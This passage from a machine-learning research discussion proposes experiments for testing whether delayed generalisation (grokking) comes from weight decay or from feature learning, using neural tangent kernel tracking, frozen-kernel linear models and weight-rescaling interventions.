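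A better test would track how well the strongest patterns in the neural tangent kernel match the task. The kernel stays constant in a linear model while test accuracy rises, whereas in the MLP of Pracher and colleagues it kept changing after fitting. Change alone isn't decisive, because weight decay shrinks the kernel even if the features keep their form, and they cite work in which the kernel moved substantially before the changes that tracked generalisation.

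A further test would be to freeze the kernel when the network fits its training set, then continue training a linear model with that kernel and the same learning rate and weight decay. If the linear model generalised at about the same time as the network, shrinking weights would be enough to explain the delayed generalisation. If its test accuracy stayed at chance, the network must have needed features that it learned later.

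Another intervention, based on Kim's theory, is to enlarge only the part of the weights that doesn't affect the training answers. Doubling b at the start of the two-weight example leaves every training answer unchanged and adds about 6,900 steps to the delay. Kim confirmed this kind of shift in a synthetic linear model. In a Transformer that has just memorised its training set, a shift of the predicted size would suggest that fading weights cause the delay, while a clearly different shift would suggest a cause the linear theory leaves out, such as feature learning.
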